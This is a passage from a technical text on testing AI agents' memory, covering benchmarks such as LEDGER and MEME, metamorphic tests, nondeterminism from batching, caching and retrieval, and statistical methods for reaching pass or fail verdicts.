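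Testers can also write such cases by hand. *MemTX* (2026) has 90, each a file with the initial contents of a shared memory, a schedule of turns, and a list of what must and must not happen. A generator covers more combinations, and the one that Islam and colleagues built for LEDGER is close to the seat test above. They start from seven properties that a correct memory should have:

| Property | Requirement | For the travel assistant |
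|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A fact from before a forget request never comes back, even in answers about the past, unless the user states it again | No aisle seat after "forget" |
| Supersession | After an accepted update, the old value is no longer the current answer | "Aisle", then "window", gives window |
| Temporal | A question about an earlier date gets the value that held then | "What did I prefer in March?" gives aisle |
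| Deduplication | Restating a fact creates no second value entry | "Aisle" twice leaves one record |
| Contamination | A less trusted source doesn't override the user | An outdated profile can't replace "aisle" |
| Abstention | With nothing relevant stored, the memory returns no value | A new customer gets a question |
| Isolation | One user's memory never reaches another | Ana's preference doesn't affect Ben |

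The tester can use the dictionary to check supersession, abstention, isolation and most aspects of deletion. Checking answers to temporal questions requires a dated list of values for each customer, and checking for contamination requires a ranking of sources. To check deduplication directly, the tester has to look inside the store.

In the LEDGER workload, each simulated user owns several software services, and each service has three to five facts, such as its database or the branch it deploys from. A state machine generates the history of each fact as a sequence of introductions, restatements, updates, contradictions and deletions. Contradictions come only from documents or the assistant, and deletions only from the user. Templates turn each event into text of the right kind, such as a user message, a log entry or a code change. The generator also mixes in small talk and messages that mention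 a topic without giving a value.

At checkpoints, the generator produces six types of question, about current values, recently updated values, values at an earlier date, contradicted values, deleted values and things nobody ever mentioned. A tiny reference model determines the right answer, which is the last value introduced or updated by the date in question, provided that no deletion came after it. The answering model fills in a value and a flag for "no answer", so a program can score every reply.

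Islam and colleagues developed their rules on five random seeds, then ran the finished systems once on five new ones. The table compares full replay, which puts the entire history into the model's input, with LEDGER+EP, a version of LEDGER that searches old conversation turns when it has no matching fact.

| | Development seeds | Held-out seeds | Long histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 3 |
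| Users per seed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sessions per seed | 48 | 48 | 360 |
| Facts per seed | 22–34 | 20–33 | 60–81 |
| Events that state, change or delete a fact, per seed | 63–105 | 64–100 | 242–329 |
| Deletions per seed | 4–7 | 5–9 | 20–32 |
| Questions in total | 512 | 526 | 1,379 |
| LEDGER+EP, correct answers | 94.3% | 91.1% | 89.7–96.2%, depending on the checkpoint |
| Full replay, correct answers | 82.1% | 83.3% | 89.4%, falling to 70.5% |

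The system's lead over full replay shrinks from 12.2 points to 7.8 on the held-out seeds, so its advantage on the development seeds was somewhat inflated. Full replay's performance declines over a simulated year and a half, which supports generating long histories.

The workload also scores the evidence, meaning the text that the memory passes to the answering model. With full replay, the evidence for 249 of the 512 development questions included a value that was out of date, too recent for the question or from an untrusted source. With LEDGER+EP, the number was 16. The answering model often chose the right value anyway, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed most of these errors. They resemble Chow's transfer errors, in which the output is right but the state is wrong.

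Plain LEDGER failed on 47 questions, and the failures came from the steps that use a language model. The deterministic core applied its rules as the reference model required. In 20 cases the language model didn't match the question to a stored fact. In another 16 it had missed the first statement of a fact, so LEDGER found nothing when asked about earlier dates.

The paper acknowledges that its results have a built-in bias. The same people wrote the workload, the reference model and LEDGER, and all three share one trust policy. In the workload, a document that contradicts the user is always wrong. A team whose documents are more up to date than its chat messages would want the opposite answers, and no question in the workload could reveal this. The held-out seeds don't help, since they use the same templates and rules. The workload also states every change as it happens, whereas real users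 may mention one afterwards, as in "we migrated last Tuesday".

Comparing several memory systems adds another source of error, because the adapters that connect them to the test can affect the results. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation framework, runs different systems through four common operations (retain, recall, delete and consolidate). It warns that a system with a different native interface needs an adapter, so the results describe the system as used through that adapter. In the LEDGER tests, the adapter for Mem0 could delete only by event identifier, so a request that merely described the fact reached Mem0 as an ordinary message. Mem0 then sent a deleted value to the answering model in 18 questions. Islam and colleagues rightly present this as a result for their configuration rather than for Mem0 in general.

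### Facts that depend on other facts

A dictionary with one slot per fact is enough as long as facts change only when somebody states a new value. Suppose a customer says, "I need an aisle seat while my knee is bad; after that I'll take the window." Two months later they mention that the knee has healed. The right answer is now "window", but the dictionary still contains "aisle" because nobody has stated a new seat preference.

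*MEME* (2026), a benchmark from KAIST, the University of Tübingen and NAVER, calls this task Cascade. In a related task called Absence, the customer explains why they want an aisle seat but not what they would want otherwise, so once the knee has healed, the assistant should treat the preference as uncertain. A third task, Deletion, checks that a fact stops appearing after the user asks to remove it. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, distinguishes Cascade, which requires the system to carry out an update rule, from Absence, which requires it to withhold a value it can no longer support.

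The reference model for these tasks is a directed graph without cycles. Facts are nodes, and an edge runs from each fact to the facts that depend on it. When a fact $p$ changes to $p^*$, the correct value of a dependent fact $v$ becomes

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(p^*) & \text{if the user has stated a rule } \phi_v \\ \bot & \text{if there is no such rule} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means "uncertain". The definition applies again to whatever depends on $v$, so one change can travel through a chain. In the seat test, "tell" would then update one entry of the dictionary and recompute everything downstream of it.

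*MEME* generates 100 conversations and 684 questions from two hand-made graphs, one with 39 facts about a person's life and one with 51 about a software project. Invented names keep models from guessing the answers. For the three tasks above, a system gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change, so a system that never stored the fact can't pass by accident.

All six memory systems did very badly, averaging 3% on Cascade, 2% on Absence and 17% on Deletion, compared with 62% on repeating a fact word for word. These runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and by now old model, but a stronger model alone didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4.7 managing the memory, Mem0 and Graphiti stayed at or near zero on both dependency tasks, Cascade and Absence. The only large gain came when Opus 4.7 kept everything in a single text file, which brought the scores to 32% on Cascade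 and 60% on Absence at about 23 times the original cost. Opus wrote down which facts depended on which, and when a change arrived, it found the dependent entries and rewrote them, much as the reference model does. Mem0 and Graphiti break text into separate facts and lose the wording that linked them.

A wrong answer on these tasks doesn't show which step failed. The researchers traced one conversation through every system. Graphiti had stored the change, but its search didn't return it. Mem0's search did return the change, but the answering model still gave the old value. A prompt that led the answering model through the dependency step by step raised Mem0's scores to 12% on Cascade and 38% on Absence, and raised Graphiti's by at most 16 points.

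An answer key built from planted facts can also be wrong. In the first release of *MEME*, ten Absence questions had "uncertain" as the correct answer even though the conversation stated a replacement value. The later results exclude these questions. A tester therefore has to check that the generated text contains every fact in the reference model and no others.

*MemDerive* (2026) uses a richer model, with executable scenarios that also cover sets, totals and whether a list is complete. It leaves out subjective preferences and open-ended planning, where no program can compute the answer. *MEME*'s rules all appear in the conversation. But when a customer moves to another city, most people would realise, without being given a rule, that the stored commute time is out of date. A reference model would contain that dependency only if the tester had thought of it.

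### Updates with two readings

Some messages don't settle what the new state should be. If a customer who prefers the aisle says "window this time, please", they may be making an exception or changing their mind. Memory systems have to make this decision at every write. *MEMOIR* (2026) leaves it to a language model, which compares an older entry with a newer one and labels the pair SUPERSEDES if the older one is out of date or INDEPENDENT if both can be true. If the reference model also used a language model to decide, a disagreement would show only that the two language models had interpreted the message differently.

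The easy way to handle ambiguous messages is to leave them out of the test, as the LEDGER workload does. Another way is to accept more than one answer, as some tests of concurrent software do. When several customers take tickets from a dispenser at the same time, the order isn't fixed, so more than one result is correct. Hughes shows a small test of this kind with three correct outcomes and a slightly larger one with 30. The testing tool accepts a result if at least one ordering of the calls could have produced it.

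The seat model could likewise hold a set of possible values. After "window this time", the set is {aisle, window}, and the next booking may use either seat. The assistant's choice then narrows the set to that seat. If the following booking uses the other seat and the customer has said nothing in between, no single reading of the message explains both bookings, and the test fails. This catches inconsistency without forcing one interpretation on the assistant. Each ambiguous message makes the oracle more permissive, though, so with many of them in the history, almost any behavior would pass.

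### Answers in free text

A program can check the seat field in a booking against the expected value. But when the customer asks "which seat do I like?", the answer is a sentence, so benchmarks usually have a second language model judge it. These judges agree with people most of the time. The judge in *MEME* matched a human on 98.6% of 144 answers, and the one in *EvalMem* (2026) differed from the annotators on four of 120.

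A judge can agree with human graders on most answers but be less reliable on wrong answers, which are what a tester is looking for. In *REMem* (2026), a judge and human graders agreed on 93 of 100 LoCoMo answers. The humans marked 29 of the 100 as wrong, and the judge accepted five of those, or 17%. The LoCoMo audit that Spencer cites gave the judge deliberately wrong answers, and it accepted 62.81% of them. A sample of ordinary answers contains few such cases, so a tester can learn little from it about how a judge handles them.

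The answers that are hard to judge are also typical of memory bugs. The disagreements in *EvalMem* included long answers that contained the correct value along with out-of-date details, and *LazyMem* reports judges that accepted an answer because the right name appeared next to a wrong date. After a forget request, the reply "You used to prefer the aisle, but I've deleted that" is polite and accurate, but it fails because it repeats the preference the agent was asked to forget.

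It is safer to avoid the judge where possible, either by checking a booking or by having the model fill in a fixed form, as in the LEDGER tests. The oracle can still be wrong, however. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark that compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and also looks for certain strings in the agent's reply. The study treats this oracle as a program that itself needs testing, including with cases that have known answers and 21 variants of deliberately inserted faults. For the seat test, a tester could run the checks on an assistant that always books the aisle and on one that never forgets, and make sure that both fail.

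### Histories that should end in the same state

A tester can sometimes check a system without knowing the right answer by using a metamorphic relation, which is a required relation between the outputs of two related tests. Maaz and colleagues give the example of a sine function, which must satisfy $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$ for every $x$. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to agents by rewording problems in ways that shouldn't change the result. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, extends the idea to relations over conversation histories and system states, which are the relations that matter for memory.

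The previous section asked whether two histories had left an agent in equivalent states. Here the tester constructs two histories that ought to be equivalent and checks that some continuations give the same outputs after both. For a customer who wants an aisle seat, at least four changes to the history should make no difference:

- Repetition: the customer says "aisle" twice.
- Splitting: the customer gives a two-part preference, such as "aisle by day, window at night", in two messages instead of one.
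- Override: the customer first says "window" and then replaces it with "aisle".
- Cancellation: the customer adds a temporary request and later withdraws it.

Repeating a statement is enough to expose the faulty store from the first section. If the customer says "aisle" once, asks the assistant to forget it and then books, the store is empty and the assistant asks which seat the customer wants. If the customer says "aisle" twice, the forget request deletes only one of the two records and the assistant books an aisle seat. The outputs differ, so a tester can tell without a reference model that at least one is wrong. The continuation has to include the forget request, because without it both histories lead to the same booking. An assistant that always booked an aisle seat would also pass, so these relations complement a reference model but can't replace it.

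Changing the order of messages works only for messages that don't affect each other. A seat preference and a meal preference can be swapped, but "aisle" and "window" can't. Even when messages are independent, real memory systems can be sensitive to their order. *RoutePrism* (2026) had a memory process the same sources in different orders and compared which sources it supplied for 63 questions from 29 users. The set of sources changed for between 43 and all 63 questions, depending on the reordering. *ReplayLens* (2026) changed the order in which events arrived but kept their original timestamps. A memory that drops its oldest entries when full ended up with different contents every time, so restoring it from an unordered backup would change what the agent remembers. The other three designs passed the same text to the agent regardless of order.

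U-Fuzz, the tool in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, also attaches an explicit obligation to each change it makes to a question or a memory.

### SpecPath and the missing baseline

The largest experiment with the four changes to a history tested coding agents. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took five changes developers had made to public Python projects and reduced each to a short list of required behaviours. It then used several conversations that all end with the same requirements. In one task, a program must raise an error when a required secret, such as a password, is missing. The user states this once in the direct history, but in the override history first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it.

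An agent reads the complete conversation before it starts and works on a fresh copy of the project, so no half-finished code carries over from earlier turns. Hidden tests check the result. Seven language models, each in two harnesses, made 14 configurations. Each configuration ran every history, including two control histories, three times, for 1,470 runs.

A block covers one task, one configuration and one repeat across all five main histories. Because of service outages and missing records, 127 of the 210 blocks are complete. The agent succeeded on the direct history in 100 of these. The last column of the table shows how many of those 100 failed on each of the other four histories.

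| History | How the requirements appear | Average success | Failures in 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Once, in full | 78.8% | – |
| Repetition | Twice | 75.8% | 19 |
| Splitting | In parts, over several turns | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | After an old version that they replace | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | After a temporary request that the user withdraws | 80.3% | 13 |

The four altered histories average 78.7%, almost the same as the direct history, but 35 of the 100 blocks failed on at least one altered history. Wu and colleagues conclude that the average can stay stable even when individual results depend on how the requirements were reached.

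That conclusion needs a comparison with plain reruns, because a coding agent can also fail on a second attempt at exactly the same request. Suppose that after one success, every further run fails 10% of the time, whichever history the agent reads. The chance of at least one failure in four independent runs is

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344.$$

About 34 of 100 blocks would then fail somewhere even if the history had no effect at all.

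The failure counts in the table support the same conclusion. There were 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13% per run. If the failures were independent, roughly 42 blocks would have contained at least one. The actual number is lower because the failures cluster in some blocks, as we would expect if certain agents are unreliable on certain tasks. Repetition also caused the most failures, which outdated requirements can't easily explain, since a repeated conversation contains none. These results don't rule out an effect of the history, because a moderate effect and ordinary randomness would both produce numbers like these.

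The design excludes some explanations. Two reviewers read all 25 conversations independently and recovered the same final requirements each time, so the histories ask for the same thing. One control history reworded the direct request, and the other padded it with neutral turns to the length of the cancellation history. Compared with the direct history, average success changed by −3.1 points (95% interval −10.9 to +5.6) and −4.0 points (−8.1 to +0.1), respectively. A very large average penalty for new wording or extra length is therefore unlikely. But averages can stay level while individual blocks change, as the finding about 35 blocks showed. The matching control would count the direct successes that fail on the reworded request.

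Failures appeared in all three repeats and all five tasks, so a single bad batch can't explain them, but random variation between runs would also produce failures throughout. The repeats include up to three runs of the direct history for the same agent and task. Counting how often one of these runs succeeds and another fails would give a first estimate of the rerun failure rate, which the calculation above had to assume. The cleanest baseline would be four extra runs of the direct history in every block, scored in the same way as the four altered ones. Wu and colleagues note that separate runs remain random even with a fixed configuration, and they don't claim to have found the cause of the failures.

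A further gap is that the tested agents had the whole conversation in their input, so the tests did not cover storing or retrieving it from persistent memory. The same design would work for the travel assistant if each turn became a separate session. It would easily catch the faulty seat store, which always fails after a repeated "aisle" and never after a single one. But a single pair of runs would usually miss the fault in a memory system whose language model merges the two statements correctly in nine runs out of ten.

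## Randomness in model output and retrieval, and how to reach a verdict

If a memory system correctly merges two statements about a seat in nine runs out of ten, a tester who runs the history once will probably see it pass. The number of runs needed depends partly on what makes the results vary. A tester can switch off some causes of variation. Others have no effect when the tester repeats the same history, but change the result when the customer mentions something new.

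Tests of the harness with a mock rarely need more than one run. The variation comes from the language models and from retrieval.

### Sampling and batching

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token $i$ in a fixed vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

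The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, at temperature zero, always takes the most probable one. Even the random draw is repeatable in principle because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the random numbers come from a deterministic generator. A run with the same seed, model, input and arithmetic therefore produces the same text.

In practice the arithmetic often differs, which is why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Horace He and colleagues explained the main reason in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It works like this:

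1. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.
2. Each layer of a language model adds up long lists of numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) may cut such a list into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the results.
3. The number of pieces depends on how much work arrives at once. When there is little work, cutting the list into more pieces keeps more of the processor busy.
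4. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
5. The same request may therefore go through its additions in a different order on a second try. The scores change slightly, and if two tokens were almost tied, the other one can win.
6. The model reads its own output as it goes along, so every later token now follows a different text.

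According to a forum summary of the post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, most GPU operations in a language model give identical results when the same batch runs twice, but output varies because other users' requests change the batch. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Other users' requests also affect output on servers that run on other kinds of chip, according to a passage that Willison quotes in his blog entry *11th September 2025*.

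In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary by running test questions 50 times in batches of 2 to 16, with other randomly chosen questions. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, because when one score is far ahead, a small change to it barely affects the softmax. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably, and more so in larger batches. For the travel assistant, the risk would be greatest where the model is undecided, for example between calling the delete function and merely confirming the request. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how sensitive an answer is, which would take less computation than repeating the question.

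A single changed token can change the rest of a model's output. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 output tokens each. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is a set of batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In one test, they made every repeated answer identical but took 42 seconds for a task that normally took 26, according to the forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on this work.

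Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. The loss can be larger when only some requests need to be deterministic, because all requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Throughput for eleven requests run together fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them had to be deterministic.

Their system, LLM-42, lets the fast kernels generate a stretch of tokens and then checks it. The check processes a fixed number of tokens at a time. GPU kernels normally add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so the result of the check doesn't depend on the server's load. The system keeps all tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the intermediate results that the fast kernels stored, since these could affect later tokens.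 In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be deterministic, it redid at most 11% of the tokens and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower. These figures come from one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

All of this requires control of the server. A tester who uses a model through a provider's interface can often set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching in a managed service.

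### Cached and recomputed input

At every step, an agent sends the model its entire conversation so far, so most of each request repeats the previous one. Servers save work by storing the intermediate results for the repeated beginning, a technique called prefix caching. Reusing these results may change the answer, although it shouldn't, because the server processes fewer tokens at once than if it recomputed everything and may add numbers in a different order.

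*Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) measured the effect on agents. It used 80 multi-turn episodes from a public tool-use benchmark, with about ten requests per episode. Every run used temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time, which rules out sampling and batching. The ten configurations combined three small open models, several number formats and two serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM.

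| Comparison | Episodes that differed, by configuration |
|---|---|
| Cache off, run twice | 0% in all ten |
| Cache on against cache off | 36.2% to 91.2% |
| Cache on, run twice | 8.8% to 77.5% |

With the cache off, all 277,280 tokens had identical probabilities in both runs, so nothing else in the set-up was random. With the cache on, the first difference typically appeared within the first four or so requests, so it could affect several later ones.

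Most of the apparent randomness in the last row has a definite cause. llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations, and its contents depend on everything the server has processed since it started. In the configuration that varied most, switching off this cache reduced the number of episodes that changed on a repeat from 31 of 80 to 1. The remaining one was the first episode, which had started with an empty cache in one run and a filled one in the other. When the experimenters restored the same cache contents before each run, cached answers and recomputed answers each repeated exactly, though the two still differed from each other.

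The server's cache is therefore another place, like the memory store and the booking database, where past events can affect the next answer. It holds no readable seat preference, and on a shared server its contents may depend on other customers' requests.

Number formats also matter, and many people compress model weights to fewer bits. For one model on llama.cpp, the share of episodes that differed between cached and recomputed input rose from 37.4% with 16-bit weights to 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Near-ties between tokens were hardly more common with 4-bit weights, but the disturbance was larger. It shrank again when the same 4-bit weights ran through the 16-bit kernels.

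These percentages are easy to misread because an episode counted as different if a single token changed. On 500 school mathematics problems with 4-bit weights, 12 answers changed between right and wrong. There were 453 correct answers with recomputed input and 459 with cached input, a difference well within chance. The agent episodes can't show whether the cache affects task success, because the models solved at most 18.8% of them. So the cache makes individual runs hard to reproduce, but there is no sign that it makes the model worse on average.

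### Retrieval that changes between runs

Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can answer differently if retrieval returns different notes. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) tests several possible causes of such differences in retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts and gives the best matches to a language model, much as an agent does with its memories. The table shows the paper's results alongside the causes that matter for agents.

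| Possible cause | Effect that Wang and Tallent measured |
|---|---|
| Random construction of the index | None in five runs with fixed seeds |
| A different embedding model | Top-50 lists have only 43% to 54% of items in common |
| New items in the collection | 79% to 81% of the old top 50 remain |
| Order in which items arrive | No test |
| Tied scores | No test |
| Ranking by recency | No test |
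| Search queries that a model writes | No test |

*Random construction.* Comparing a query with every stored item is slow in a large collection, so many systems use an approximate index that examines only some of them. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links items to their near neighbours in a graph and searches by moving from neighbour to neighbour. IVF (inverted file) sorts items into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query. Both involve random choices, HNSW while it builds the graph and IVF when it picks starting points for the clusters, so two indexes of the same notes could miss different notes. Wang and Tallent fixed the random seeds, rebuilt each kind of index five times, and got the same results in the same order every time, even when they spread the collection over four machines. Their experiment shows that a tester can remove this randomness, but it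 didn't measure how large the effect is in a product that leaves the seeds free. A small personal memory store may not need an approximate index.

*Insertion order.* HNSW links each new item to items already present, so inserting the same notes in a different order can produce a different graph. Order also matters before indexing in any memory system that decides how to store a fact by looking at older ones.

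Two records with the same text have the same embedding, so their scores tie for every query. Their order then depends on something else, such as their position in the store, which can change after a backup or a rebuild. If a customer said "aisle" in January and again in June, a delete function that removes only the top match may remove either record.

Some systems add a bonus for recent notes, which makes the ranking depend on the clock. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.10 and halves every 30 days. An aisle note from 30 days ago has a similarity of 0.84 to the query, and a window note from today has 0.80. With the bonus added, the window note leads today, 0.90 to 0.89. Thirty days later, with no new messages, the aisle note leads, 0.865 to 0.85. A test that runs the whole history within a minute will miss this change unless the tester can set the clock.

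In some agents, the model writes the queries used to search memory. It might write "seat preference" in one run and "Lisbon flight details" in the next, and the two searches can return different notes. Randomness in the model's output can therefore change what is retrieved, even if the index always returns the same notes for the same query.

*The embedding model.* Wang and Tallent compared three embedding models on 5,000 documents. Any two models agreed on about half of the top 50 results and ranked even the shared documents quite differently. The index could not have caused these differences, because the search was exact. Each model gave identical embeddings every time, so the embedding model doesn't cause variation between runs. But replacing it can change what an agent remembers as much as replacing the language model can, so test results from before the change no longer apply.

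### Retrieval that repeats and still shifts

The finding about new items needs a closer look because an agent's memory consists mostly of them. Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained, and these kept exactly the same relative order.

Exact search would have produced both results. The original documents made up 80% of the enlarged collection, so new documents should take about a fifth of the places if they are as relevant as the old ones. The old documents keep their relative order because a document's similarity to a query doesn't depend on what else is in the store. New documents push old ones down the list, and any old document that falls below the cut-off disappears from the model's input.

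This may not matter much with a top 50, but it can with a short list. Suppose the travel assistant retrieves only the two best notes, each with its date, and a customer writes "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday". In a session earlier today, the customer happened to mention a sister in Lisbon.

| Note | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: "Prefers aisle seats on flights" | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
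| Today: "Has a sister in Lisbon" | 0.64 | – | 2 |
| June: "Wants the window from now on" | 0.61 | 2 | 3 |

Without the note about the sister, the model receives both seat notes, sees that the window note is newer, and books a window seat. With it, the model receives the aisle note and the note about the sister, and books an aisle seat. The memory system then processes the exchange and stores "Booked an aisle seat to Lisbon, as preferred", with today's date. This new note closely matches any later request for a flight. At the next booking, the two best matches are likely to be the new note and the one from January, and both are for the aisle. Deleting the note about the sister no longer helps. The change in ranking altered an answer, which altered the store, so every later state contains a preference that the customer gave up in June.

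This fault is deterministic. If the tester restores the store and repeats the booking a hundred times, the assistant books an aisle seat every time, and without the remark about the sister it always books a window seat. Repeating either run therefore can't reveal that an irrelevant remark changed the seat. To find this fault, the tester has to vary the history, for example by adding unrelated facts and requiring that the seat stay the same, which is another metamorphic relation. But when retrieval varies between identical runs, a single history fails some of the time, and the tester has to repeat it to measure how often.

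Retrieving more notes would protect the window note in this example, but longer lists can also make answers less accurate. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) gave a language model between two and five passages per question. With five passages instead of three, the search found the right source for 83.4% of questions, up from 77.8%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The model was small and old and could read only 512 tokens, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents.

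### A verdict is a claim about a failure probability

If the same history can pass on one run and fail on the next, the tester can estimate the probability $p$ that a run fails, rather than simply report that "the assistant forgets seat preferences." This probability is specific to the version of the agent, the history or method of generating histories, and the oracle.

A single failure already proves something, provided that the oracle is right: the assistant can fail. A single pass proves very little. Suppose $n$ independent runs all pass. If the failure probability were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

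$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 clean runs, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139$, so an assistant that books the forgotten seat for one customer in eight could still have produced 20 clean runs. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299. When the bound is small, it is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ clean runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
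|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |

The same formula applies to the memory system that merges two statements wrongly in one run out of ten. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure also increases the number of runs needed to establish the bound, and with one failure the tester needs 93 runs in total to get the bound below 5%.

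These numbers assume independent runs, and tests of agents can break that assumption in two ways. First, bookings within one history affect each other. If there are twenty, a wrong note written at the third can spoil the other seventeen, and a store that happens to be right will keep them all right. Each whole history therefore counts as one run, and each has to start from the same restored state. Second, separate runs can be too similar. With temperature zero, no batching and the cache off, the second run in the cache study was a copy of the first, so 59 repeats under those conditions would amount to a single run. Deterministic inference works well for reproducing a known failure, but to estimate how often customers will meet one, the tester has to vary whatever varies in production, such as the sampling seed.

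The tester can also use each run to test a different history. If a generator produces 59 random histories and each passes once, the 5% bound applies to the average failure rate over everything the generator might produce. This is often better because it gives a fault like the one with the sister a chance to appear, but it provides weaker evidence about any one history. A history that always fails but comes up only once in a thousand draws will probably be missed.

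The bound also depends on the oracle's accuracy. If the oracle is a language model that accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers, the tester sees failures at a rate of $(1-a)p$. The audit of the LoCoMo benchmark mentioned earlier found a judge that accepted 62.81% of deliberately wrong answers. With such a judge, 59 runs with no detected failures would bound the real failure probability at $0.0495 / 0.3719$, or about 13%.

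### Three possible verdicts

Most test tools report either a pass or a failure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March 2026 with an open-source tool, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide. The tester sets a minimum pass rate $\theta$, and the tool computes a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate, using a standard formula called the Wilson interval. The verdict is then

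- pass if the whole interval is at or above $\theta$,
- fail if the whole interval is below $\theta$,
- inconclusive otherwise.

In Bhardwaj's example, the required pass rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the interval goes from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes. An agent that never fails needs far fewer runs. For $n$ clean runs the lower end of the Wilson interval is $n/(n + 3.84)$, so meeting a required pass rate of 95% takes 73 clean runs. That is more than the 59 above because the interval allows for error in both directions.

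Under Bhardwaj's rule, a new version counts as a regression from the old one only if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum $\delta$ that the tester chose. The minimum keeps a large test suite from flagging a drop of half a percentage point. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If 50 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. The tool therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

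### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs if the answer is obvious after ten. Checking the results after every run and stopping when they look good is worse, because each check is another opportunity to pass by chance. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, controls the error rates even when testers check the results after every run. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents.

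The tester names two pass rates, an acceptable one and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%. After each run the test adds the logarithm of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the result:

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = +0.693$$

Testing stops with a pass when the total falls to $\ln(\beta/(1-\alpha))$ and with a failure when it rises to $\ln((1-\beta)/\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of failing a good agent, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of passing a bad one. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the limits are $-2.25$ and $+2.89$. Twenty clean runs bring the total to $-2.36$, so the agent passes. One failure cancels almost six passes, so an agent that fails once needs at least 26 runs to pass. If the first five runs all fail, the test ends with a failure.

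So 20 clean runs are enough for a pass here, although they leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure probability. The same runs would be inconclusive under the interval rule, which requires evidence that the pass rate is at least 90%, whereas the sequential test requires only that 90% explain the results sufficiently better than 80% does. This weaker requirement may be acceptable for a shopping assistant's product search, but for requests to forget something, a tester would want to set the two rates much higher. Distinguishing 99% from 95% with the same error risks takes 55 runs even if the agent passes every one.

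The sample sizes that Bhardwaj gives for the example with 90% and 80% don't follow from the report's own formulas. For a test with a fixed number of runs, the formula is

$$n = 2r(1-r)\left(\frac{1.960 + 1.282}{\delta}\right)^2 = 2 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 \cdot \left(\frac{3.242}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 190,$$

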